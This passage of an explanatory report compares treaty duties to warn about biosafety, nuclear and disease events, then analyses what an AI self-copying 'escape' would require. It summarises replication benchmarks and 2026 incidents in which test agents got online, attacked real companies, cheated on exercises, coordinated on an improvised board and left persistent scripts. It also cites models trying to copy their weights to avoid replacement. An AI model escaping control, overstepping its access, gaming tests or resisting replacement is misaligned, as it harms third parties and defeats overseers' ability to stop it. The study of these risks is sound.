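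If a release meets the harm threshold, a private warning alone does not satisfy Article 17. The shortfall may matter little in practice if every country at risk receives the warning, but a warning sent through an EU procedure does not automatically reach Serbia or Ukraine.

Private warnings seem to be rare outside the EU. Of the 142 Parties that answered the secretariat's question, 133 said that, by 2011, they had never received information about a possible crossing from any source. Some ministries may have forgotten a telephone call or never told the official who filled in the form, but it is hard to believe that governments were regularly warning each other when so few reported receiving a warning.

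### Neglect or deliberate silence

Some governments may stay silent about escapes because they fear losing export sales. The reports contain no direct evidence of this, but a government that was hiding an escape would be unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

Governments also fail to post information they have little reason to hide, such as the approval of a modified maize, which the company that applied for it already knows about. In the fourth reports, 21 Parties had approved imports of LMOs for release into the environment, and 18 of them had posted none of those decisions. Mexico told the secretariat about 86 release permits, but the secretariat found only one matching decision on the register. Of the 33 Parties that had taken decisions on modified crops for food, feed or processing, 19 had posted none of them.

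This gap is probably smaller than it looks. The secretariat points out that Parties may have counted decisions that did not involve an import, and that some did not tick the right box when they posted a decision. Neglect is a more natural explanation than secrecy for the rest. China, Costa Rica, Georgia, Sudan and Uruguay all reported that they had returned or destroyed illegally imported organisms, or would do so. None of them posted the cases or explained why not, which seems to have been an oversight.

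Many biosafety offices are small. According to the CBD Secretariat, about half of the Parties with permanent biosafety staff in 2016 had fewer than five such staff. In the data for the 2020 assessment, 94% of Parties had permanent staff, but only 47% thought they had enough. An official who has to choose between tracing a shipment of modified cotton and filling in an online form about it will usually trace the shipment first.

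The record on illegal movements also gives a rough idea of how much the empty register can reveal. If *n* governments each owe a notice, and each has a probability *q* of posting it, the chance that no notice appears is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Five of the 28 Parties that knew of illegal movements posted at least one. Suppose each Party that owes an Article 17 notice has the same chance of posting it, about 18%. If all seven Parties with reported releases had owed a notice, there would still have been a 25% chance that none would have posted one. If 20 governments had owed a notice, that chance would fall to about 2%.

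So the empty register is poor evidence that no government owed a warning. It is better evidence that there weren't dozens of governments that knew about a dangerous escape, but this depends heavily on *q*, the chance that a government posts a notice it owes. Governments post decisions on food and feed crops more often, with 14 of the 33 Parties that had taken such decisions posting at least one. If governments reported dangerous escapes at that rate, the chance that seven who knew of one would all post nothing is only 2%. But a government might be much less willing to publicise a dangerous escape than a seized bag of seed. Then *q* would be far below 18%, and the register could be empty even if many more escapes had gone unreported.

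Deliberate silence is most plausible for escapes that appear in no national report. It is less plausible for the three Parties that reported releases but notified nobody, because they were willing to mention the releases in a public document. Even so, they risked little by reporting them, since a national report may appear years after the event and an answer of "one to four" releases gives a grain buyer nothing to act on.

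### Telling the explanations apart

The national reports cannot show how much each explanation contributes, but fairly simple inquiries could. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and if nearly all the escapes were harmless, Article 17 may not need changing.

| Explanation | How to test it | What would help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The organisms were harmless | Ask independent scientists to assess the reported releases, using conditions in the countries the organisms could reach | Very little, apart from publishing the reasons for not warning |
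| Nobody noticed the escapes | Sample plants and animals near borders, and compare the results with what governments have reported | Laboratories, training and access to detection methods |
| Governments warned each other privately | Ask the 15 Parties how they learned of the organisms entering their territory | Copying existing messages to the register automatically |
| Officials neglected to post notices | Send each government that reports a release a draft notice to approve, and see how many do | Reminders, simpler forms and more staff |
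| Governments chose to stay silent | Check whether silence is more common when valuable exports are at risk | Independent checks, and less severe trade reactions to honest reports |

The easiest test would be to ask the 15 Parties how they learned of the organisms, which could start with an e-mail to each. If most had heard from the country of release, Article 17 would be working better than it appears from the register. If they had found the organisms themselves or read about them in the press, warnings had not reached them, though the country of release might reply that it did not know or that the organism was harmless.

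The draft notices would take more work but could be especially useful. The secretariat already writes to governments when their reports don't match their register entries, so it could attach a draft notice with the known details filled in. Governments that had forgotten to send a warning would have little reason to refuse. A refusal would not prove concealment, since the organism might fall below the harm threshold, but the secretariat could ask for the reasoning. At present, a government can report a release without warning other countries or explaining why it didn't.

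## Warning duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Under Article 17, the State of origin judges whether an escape calls for a warning, and in April 2024 the Biosafety Clearing-House held no real notices. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also relies on the State of origin's judgement, but radiation is easy to detect from abroad, so a government is less able to hide an accident. The International Health Regulations, the main rules on disease outbreaks, give governments more precise questions to answer and let the World Health Organization (WHO) act on reports from other sources. The convention and the Regulations have both had much harder tests than Article 17.

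### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first looked for a leak in their own plant. Other Swedish monitoring stations then found the same contamination, and the wind direction suggested that it came from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident. The Soviet government made its first public statement nearly 68 hours after the explosion, in a few sentences on the evening television news.

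The delay mattered because some of the best protective measures are simple but have to start early. Farmers can keep cows off contaminated grass, and iodine tablets protect the thyroid best if people take them shortly before or after exposure. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, had published guidelines on warning neighbouring countries, but they were voluntary. After Chernobyl, government experts drafted a binding treaty in about four weeks, and the IAEA's members adopted it five months after the explosion.

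The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to warn others when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The accident must involve a listed facility or activity. The list includes waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so it covers reactors on submarines. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but governments may report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would report accidents with weapons.

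"Could be" is an easier test to meet than Article 17's "likely". However, the convention sets no level of radiation that counts as significant and does not specify who decides, so in practice the country where the accident happened decides.

That country must send a short notice "forthwith" to the states at risk and to the IAEA, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. More detailed data must follow "promptly". They include:

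- the facility and the known or assumed cause;
- the quantity, composition and effective height of the release, as far as is practicable;
- current and forecast weather and water conditions;
- monitoring results and the predicted behaviour of the release over time;
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site.

The government has to send only the information it has at the time, but must keep adding to it. Sending the notice first and the details later removes a common reason for delay, since an official can report that a reactor is on fire before anyone knows how much has escaped. A neighbour can use the forecasts to run its own calculations of where the cloud will go. The convention's duty to consult is weaker than Article 17's because the country has only to respond to a neighbour's request, "as far as is reasonably practicable", whereas Article 17 requires the State of origin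 to begin the consultation.

The IAEA must pass the first notice on at once to the convention's parties, its own members and any other states that may be affected, and must supply the detailed data on request. A government in an emergency can therefore notify the IAEA instead of contacting each country itself. Contact points, including one at the IAEA, must be available continuously, which the Cartagena Protocol does not require.

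The convention does not let the IAEA investigate a suspected accident or demand an answer from a silent government. However, a country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA for help if its neighbour has a nuclear programme but has not joined the convention. The IAEA must then look into setting up a radiation monitoring system in the country that asked. Such a system would partly substitute for a warning that the neighbour has no treaty duty to send.

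### How the nuclear convention has worked

The biggest test since Chernobyl came in March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The first warning worked reasonably well. Japan informed the IAEA the same day, so no other country had to learn of the accident from its own radiation alarms. The information that followed was less satisfactory. Within a week the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for more timely and detailed information. In April the plant's operator released about 11,500 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water, and South Korea complained that it had received no advance notice.

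In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally, but no government reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) combined measurements from many countries and concluded that the release had probably happened in the southern Urals, in Russia. The region contains Mayak, a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible.

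The ruthenium concentrations over the rest of Europe were harmless, so even a government that knew of the release could have argued that it had no safety significance for another state. Governments have made similar arguments about petunias and aquarium fish. The ruthenium case differs because other countries detected the release anyway. Air samplers run all the time and can detect a release even if nobody knows in advance what a particular plant might emit, whereas a laboratory testing a wild carp has to know which inserted DNA to look for.

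### Four questions about an outbreak

WHO's members adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The Regulations bind 197 parties, nearly every country. Each government must notify WHO of any event on its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

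An official would struggle to apply that definition to the first few patients in a hospital. Annex 2 of the Regulations therefore turns it into four questions, which the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, sets out in PAHO's *Risk assessment*:

1. **Is the public health impact serious?** An unusually large number of deaths suggests that it is, and so do infected health workers, because they may be a sign that the disease passes easily between people.
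2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** The cause may be unknown, or a familiar disease may have appeared in a place or season where doctors don't normally see it.
3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** Officials would consider whether patients had recently travelled, for example, or whether there were similar cases abroad.
4. **Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?** The answer may be yes if earlier outbreaks of the same kind led to border closures, or if the suspected source is an exported food.

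A government must notify WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. It must assess any event for which even one answer may be yes, according to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox, poliomyelitis from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS, regardless of the answers to the questions.

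Suppose three nurses in a port city fall ill with a fever that no laboratory can identify. The event is unusual because the cause is unknown, and a cluster among hospital staff makes the impact potentially serious. The government must notify WHO even if it thinks the fever will probably never leave the city, whereas it could wait under Article 17's test of "likely" harm abroad.

Officials answering the four questions still have to judge what is "serious" or "significant". But the questions make it harder for them to replace a low threshold with a higher one, as Mexico and the Netherlands may have done under Article 17. A reviewer can ask which of the four answers was no, and why. A similar list for modified organisms might include whether the organism can breed, whether a wild relative lives across the border and whether anyone has tested the organism in that environment.

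The notice is due within 24 hours of the assessment, so a government that has not finished its assessment has not missed the deadline. The Regulations also require governments to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, a duty that WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) kept in the revised text. Together the two limits allow about three days from the time a report reaches the national level. If a government has too little information to answer the questions, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

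### When a government says nothing

WHO may use reports from sources such as newspapers, doctors and automated internet searches, without waiting for a government to report an outbreak. Before acting on such a report, it must assess it, tell the government concerned and try to get the report verified. WHO normally names its source to governments and may keep the name confidential only for a good reason.

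WHO also receives reports from other governments. If a traveller arrives with an infection that could spread, or a shipment of food turns out to carry one, the receiving country must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Under Article 17, by contrast, a Party that finds a modified organism from abroad has no duty to alert anyone merely because the organism has arrived.

Once WHO asks a government to verify a report, the government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government refuses and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, while taking the government's views into account. WHO cannot send inspectors without permission. It can put pressure on a government mainly because other countries may learn of the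 outbreak even if the government stays silent.

WHO treats most of what governments tell it as confidential at first. It passes on what other countries need in order to respond, but in general it may not make a government's notice widely available until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found one of a few other grounds for urgency. Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to report early, because a false alarm need not drive tourists away, but it can also delay information that other countries urgently need. A notice on the Biosafety Clearing-House, by contrast, is public from the start.

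### The first weeks of COVID-19

In May 2020 WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The resulting Independent Panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reconstructed the outbreak's first weeks in *COVID-19* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory. |
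| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. |
| 31 December | The press reports one of the notices, and WHO learns of the outbreak. |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO's regional office asks China for more information. |
| 3 January | WHO formally requests verification. China gives initial information about 44 cases. |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments. |
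| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm publicly that the virus spreads between people. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency. |

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from an email sent by Taiwan's disease control agency, which had seen press reports; an alert on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks; and a public bulletin from the Wuhan health commission, which WHO's China office noticed. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government under the Regulations. Local doctors and officials had raised the alarm quickly, and because WHO could use other sources, the news reached it within about a day of the hospital notices. If WHO had been able to act only on official notices, as the IAEA largely has to under the nuclear convention,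 it would probably have acted later.

The cluster seems to have met the Annex 2 test by the end of December. It was unusual because its cause was unknown, and a serious impact was plausible because a laboratory had by then found signs of a new coronavirus resembling SARS. Even so, a government that received the first report on 30 December could have used the full three days, notified WHO on 2 January and still met both time limits.

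The Independent Panel concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and that the Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". News and scientific data moved almost instantly, while official information went through one stage of confirmation after another. The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. Early estimates put the doubling time at about a week, so infections would have grown six- or sevenfold between 31 December and the public confirmation on 20 January.

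Faster notices would not have solved everything, because a warning helps only if governments act on it. When WHO declared an emergency, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, yet most governments did little until March. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". The Regulations do not oblige governments to do anything in particular once WHO has declared an emergency.

The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and did not set out to assign blame. China objected to the panel's interim findings. According to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, China described its measures as a contribution to the world and asked for a more balanced assessment.

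### Omicron and the price of a warning

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusually large number of mutations. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had detected it at about the same time. WHO named it Omicron the next day, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. In *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the country's foreign ministry, DIRCO, compared the bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" and pointed out that other countries had found cases with no recent link to the region but had faced a very different reaction.

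By early December, 37 countries had reported 635 Omicron cases, 228 of them in South Africa and 143 in the United Kingdom, according to the African Union (2021). Some patients in Europe and the United States had not travelled, so the variant was already spreading there. Yet most of the border closures applied only to southern African countries, some of which had no known cases. The bans damaged the region's economies and made it harder for its scientists to get the chemicals they needed to track the variant, which cut off some of the information other countries most wanted.

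The governments that imposed the bans had some justification. On 26 November they knew little about the variant except that it looked dangerous, and a few days' delay can give hospitals time to prepare. WHO's regional director for Africa, Matshidiso Moeti, accepted that travel restrictions "may play a role in slightly reducing the spread", as quoted in PBS's *WHO criticizes travel bans on southern African countries* (2021). This justification became much weaker once it was clear that Omicron was spreading on several continents, but the United States kept its ban on travellers from eight southern African countries until 31 December.

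The Regulations are meant to prevent excessive restrictions. A government may go beyond WHO's advice, but its measures must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If the measures seriously disrupt travel, the government must explain them to WHO within 48 hours. WHO can then ask the government to reconsider, but cannot make it lift them. Under the fourth question in Annex 2, the duty to report is stronger when other countries are more likely to impose restrictions, so it can be strongest when an honest report would do the reporting country the most harm.

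Democracy Now!'s *UN chief blasts travel apartheid as nations deny entry to Africans* (2021) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, criticised the "collective" punishment of Africans for sharing scientific information. In UN News' *Omicron COVID variant underlines need for global 'pandemic treaty'*, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said more generally that "our current system disincentivizes countries from alerting others". How much the bans deterred later reports is hard to measure, because governments don't disclose the outbreaks they conceal, but health ministers deciding whether to report an alarming test result will surely remember what happened to South Africa.

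### Making it cheaper to warn

A simple calculation shows what might change a government's mind. Suppose that a warning will cost a country *L* in lost trade and travel, and that it will receive help worth *H* if it gives one. If it stays silent, there is a probability *d* that others find out, in which case it suffers the same loss *L* plus a further penalty *P* for hiding the danger. On these terms, warning is the cheaper choice when *L* − *H* is less than *d* × (*L* + *P*), which means when *d* is greater than

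(*L* − *H*) / (*L* + *P*)

With no help and no penalty, this fraction equals 1. A country is then never better off warning than staying silent, however good foreign detection is. If the loss is 100, a penalty of 50 lowers the threshold to about 67%. Adding help worth 20 lowers it to 53%. If more moderate responses from other countries also reduce the loss to 50, the threshold is 30%.

Real governments have other reasons to warn, including protecting their own people and being treated fairly by neighbours in future. Some also have a reason to stay silent, because the official who sends the warning may lose their job even if the country gains. Still, the calculation helps to explain why better detection is not enough. It works much better when countries that report receive help and the countries they warn respond with restraint.

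The Independent Panel found that public health officials at every level "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak that could spread. It called for rewards for early action, but most of its specific proposals would have made it harder to stay silent. It wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send experts to outbreak sites at short notice. It also proposed a fund that could pay out $50–100 billion quickly once WHO had declared a pandemic. Clark argued that "sensitivities about sovereignty" should not delay an alert, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*.

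Governments might tell WHO less if they knew it would publish everything immediately. This is a real risk for information that WHO could not get any other way. The risk is a weaker objection to immediate publication when newspapers have already reported the outbreak, as in Wuhan, because confidentiality then protects very little. A sensible compromise might be for WHO to keep information confidential briefly, perhaps for two days, when a government reports first, and to publish immediately when it discovers an outbreak from other sources.

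Paying countries to report outbreaks could encourage exaggerated claims, and a poor country might come to depend on the payments. Payments that cover only documented losses from foreign restrictions would reduce this danger. The countries that impose the restrictions could contribute to the cost, which would give them a reason to lift a useless ban sooner. However, wealthy governments have shown little interest in promising such payments.

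WHO's members agreed much more modest changes on 1 June 2024. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must now have an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A new committee of governments will help countries carry out the Regulations, but it cannot penalise anyone. The changes also include a mechanism to coordinate funding, but no new fund.

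The 2024 changes left the reporting system largely as it was. Governments must still notify WHO within 24 hours of an assessment, and two yes answers still require a notice. WHO's *Article-by-article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) lists proposals from some governments to add a 48-hour limit for the assessment to the notification article itself, but the final article does not include it. WHO did not gain the power to publish without consulting the government concerned. The main change on travel bans lets WHO's director-general help the countries involved talk to each other.

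The amended text took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven countries, including the United States, Canada, Brazil and Germany, had rejected the amendments by then, and the earlier version still applies to them. Seven of the eleven rejected the amendments because their parliaments had to approve them first, and these countries plan to withdraw their rejections once that happens. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf still thought reform was too slow. In The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024), published later in the month that members agreed the changes, they warned that the world was not on course to prevent another pandemic as destructive as COVID-19.

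### The duty to warn without a treaty

A country that has joined none of these agreements may still have to warn its neighbours under customary international law. The leading case began on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had not told shipping about the minefield or warned the approaching warships. The Court based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

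Albania denied knowing about the mines. The Court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But because victims can rarely collect evidence inside another country, the Court allowed them to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had watched the channel closely, and nobody could have laid the mines without its lookouts noticing. A court could reason similarly about a government that denies knowing of an escaped organism, for example if its own inspectors had visited the laboratory the day after the escape.

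The judgment is a limited precedent because it concerned a known, deadly danger and ships that were already on their way, a much clearer case than modified pollen that may or may not harm a wild grass. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm states the duty more generally. In an emergency, the State of origin must notify the states likely to be affected without delay and by the fastest means available, and give them all relevant information it has. The articles are not a treaty, but courts can use them as evidence of customary law.

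Customary law covers countries that stay outside the treaties, such as the United States in the case of the Cartagena Protocol. It does not provide a contact point, a standard form or an organisation that can ask a silent government what has happened. The three written duties differ most on that last point:

| | Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol | Nuclear notification convention | International Health Regulations |
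|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that leads or may lead to an accidental crossing, by an organism likely to do significant harm | An accident that has caused or may cause a release across a border that could matter for another state's radiological safety | An event with a yes answer to two of four questions, or a case of one of four listed diseases |
| Judge of the trigger | In practice, the State of origin | In practice, the country where the accident happened | The government where the event happens; WHO can ask it to verify reports, and decides whether to declare an emergency |
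| Deadline | As soon as the Party knows | "Forthwith" for the notice and "promptly" for the data | 24 hours after the assessment, and 24 hours to answer a request for verification |
| Recipient | The states at risk, the public register and, where appropriate, international organisations | The states at risk and the IAEA, which passes the notice on | WHO, which shares what other countries need, at first in confidence |
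| Independent sources | No provision | No provision for acting on them, though foreign monitors often detect radiation | WHO may use reports from any source, and other countries must report infections that cross their borders, as far as practicable |

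## What an escape by a self-copying AI system would be

Article 17 and the duties for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are each triggered by an event that officials can recognise. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an escape, in which an AI system, by its own actions, gets a working copy of itself running where its developer cannot stop it. In 2026 researchers showed that some AI systems can copy themselves from one computer to the next when told to. The same year, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during security tests. None of the five reported that a model had copied itself, so these attacks were not escapes in this sense.

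### What counts as an escape

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, also needs a program that passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser. A working copy has the weights, that program and a computer powerful enough to run them. A file of weights on a disk is not a working copy, though somebody could turn it into one.

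Most commercial models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. When a customer's agent books a flight, the agent's program may be on the customer's laptop, but the model is in a data centre, and the developer can cut off the agent's access to it by closing the customer's account. An agent can therefore act on computers all over the world without having escaped.

The definition works less well when a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer then cannot stop any copy, even one that someone runs lawfully. A better test for these models is whether the person who was running the system can stop the new copy.

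Publishing weights is not itself an escape, however dangerous the model, because the developer chose to do it. But it makes an escape easier, because a system built on published weights, such as those of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, does not have to steal them to copy itself.

A person stealing a model's weights is not an escape either. If a dishonest employee takes the weights and runs them abroad, the developer has lost control of a working copy, but a person moved it. The theft could lead to an escape later if the stolen model copied itself onto computers the thief did not control. The case is harder if the model persuades an employee to take the weights. It seems more natural to call that an escape, although investigators might struggle to establish who persuaded whom.

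A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and worms have existed without AI since the 1980s. An ordinary worm relies on weaknesses that its author knew about, so a software update that fixes them stops it. A self-copying AI system could look for a different weakness on each machine. If someone deliberately launched such a system and then could not stop it, the result would be both a worm and an AI escape.

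AI can also help a worm spread without any model moving to another computer. One AI assistant reads a message containing hidden instructions and passes it on to the next. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned that personal agents connected by email and shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a worm could do a lot of damage, but each developer could still switch off its own model.

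Finally, an agent that breaks into an outside computer without copying itself there is a separate case, although news reports and official notices often call this an escape too. One example is *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's cyber agency, ThaiCERT. OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environment, but the models were still running on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew they were attacking another company.

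### What a system would need to keep running

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the task of replicating and surviving on one's own into four parts. An AI system must obtain resources such as money, get hold of its weights, set itself up on computers, and stay there for a long time.

Obtaining the weights is probably the biggest obstacle for the most capable models, because their developers keep them on protected servers. A system might manage without its own copy if it had access to the weights, for instance through an account that somebody else pays for. But this would work only until somebody noticed and the developer closed the account.

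The computing power an escaped copy needs depends on the size of the model. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about seven minutes. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes, need 25 such chips just to hold it, and take nearly four and a half hours to send. Storing the weights less precisely could cut these figures by half or more, but defenders would still have much more to notice if a large model escaped.

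The system also has to pay for computers or use somebody else's without permission. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, even a copy small enough to run on one chip needs about $1,500 a month. Stolen computing power costs it nothing, but the owner may notice a higher electricity bill or a slower machine.

Avoiding shutdown becomes easier with more copies. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of finding and removing any one copy. If there is only one, it has a 10% chance of surviving. If there are 20, and the defenders' chances with each are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

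1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

In practice the chances would not be independent, because whatever led defenders to one copy would help them find the others. Whoever finds the first copy therefore has a good reason to tell other people how to recognize it.

### Tests of self-copying

Early tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves left out the hardest steps. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models with published weights had made working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine. The researchers had given the models access to the computer where the copy would run, so the trials did not test whether the models could have gained access to a computer on their own.

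AISI's RepliBench, the set of tests that Black and colleagues built around their four parts, covered more of the problem but tested each piece separately. It had 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 groups, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would have a better than even chance of solving a task under this rule. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

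Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Closed models such as Claude and GPT could not copy their own weights, which stayed with their developers, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to copy.

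| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
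| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is how often it installed another company's model on a computer it had broken into. That is still informative because Opus 4.6 would need the same skill to set up its own weights if it ever obtained them. With 36 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90%, but the rise from 6% in nine months is too large to be chance.

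The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the most realistic trial, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then shut it down.

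This was one successful chain, and the average rates were lower. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each works with probability *s*, it leaves on average

*n* × *s*

new copies. The number of copies grows if this is above 1. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need to make at least 17 attempts, and at 33% it would need four.

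Those rates would be lower on the open internet. Each target had one easy weakness and no other defences, and Air and colleagues had made sure each had a chip able to run the model, which most web servers lack. The agents also did not have to find a target or hide from anyone. On the other hand, the newest model tested dates from March 2026, and by September Anthropic was testing two later generations of Claude.

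The Palisade test also leaves open whether a system would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues summarise some evidence on this from other laboratory tests. In one from 2025, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a group of computers. In another, from 2024, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer would replace them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites the argument, from a September 2025 study, that a system's goals, autonomy and access to tools matter far more to the danger than whether it can start another copy. That seems right about how much harm an escaped system would do, but the ability to copy itself largely determines whether anybody could still switch it off.

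Developers now give the ability to self-copy less weight in deciding what safeguards a model needs. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally included autonomous replication among its safety policy's thresholds for stronger protections, demoted it in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model. The companies may well have decided that hacking ability is a better guide to the danger, but the change gives them less reason to measure and publish how well their newest models copy themselves.

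### Attacks on real systems during tests

The 2026 incidents all began with exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Testers normally switch off some safeguards for these exercises to find out what the model can do at its most dangerous.

OpenAI's case became public first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to have no internet access got online on 8 July through flaws in one of the company's internal services. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to try to cheat on their exercises. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after a security alert, and linked its agents to the attack the next day. It told Hugging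 Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have known sooner, since in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' actions, and OpenAI let the exercises resume.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents shared information on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had started all of those agents itself, as separate runs of its test, so their number does not show that the system had copied itself. Some agents left behind small programs that kept sending information to the board after the agents had stopped, but these were simple scripts, not copies of the model. The agents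 gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI did not state in its account how close this brought them to any model's weights, but it later quarantined the main model's weights and tightened access to weights generally.

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

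In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued in all four runs after identifying the company as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

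Mythos 5's behaviour is also weak evidence about whether an AI system could get resources. It tried several ways of finding money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When these failed, it found a free email provider. Renting computers for months would be harder, but the model was at least persistent.

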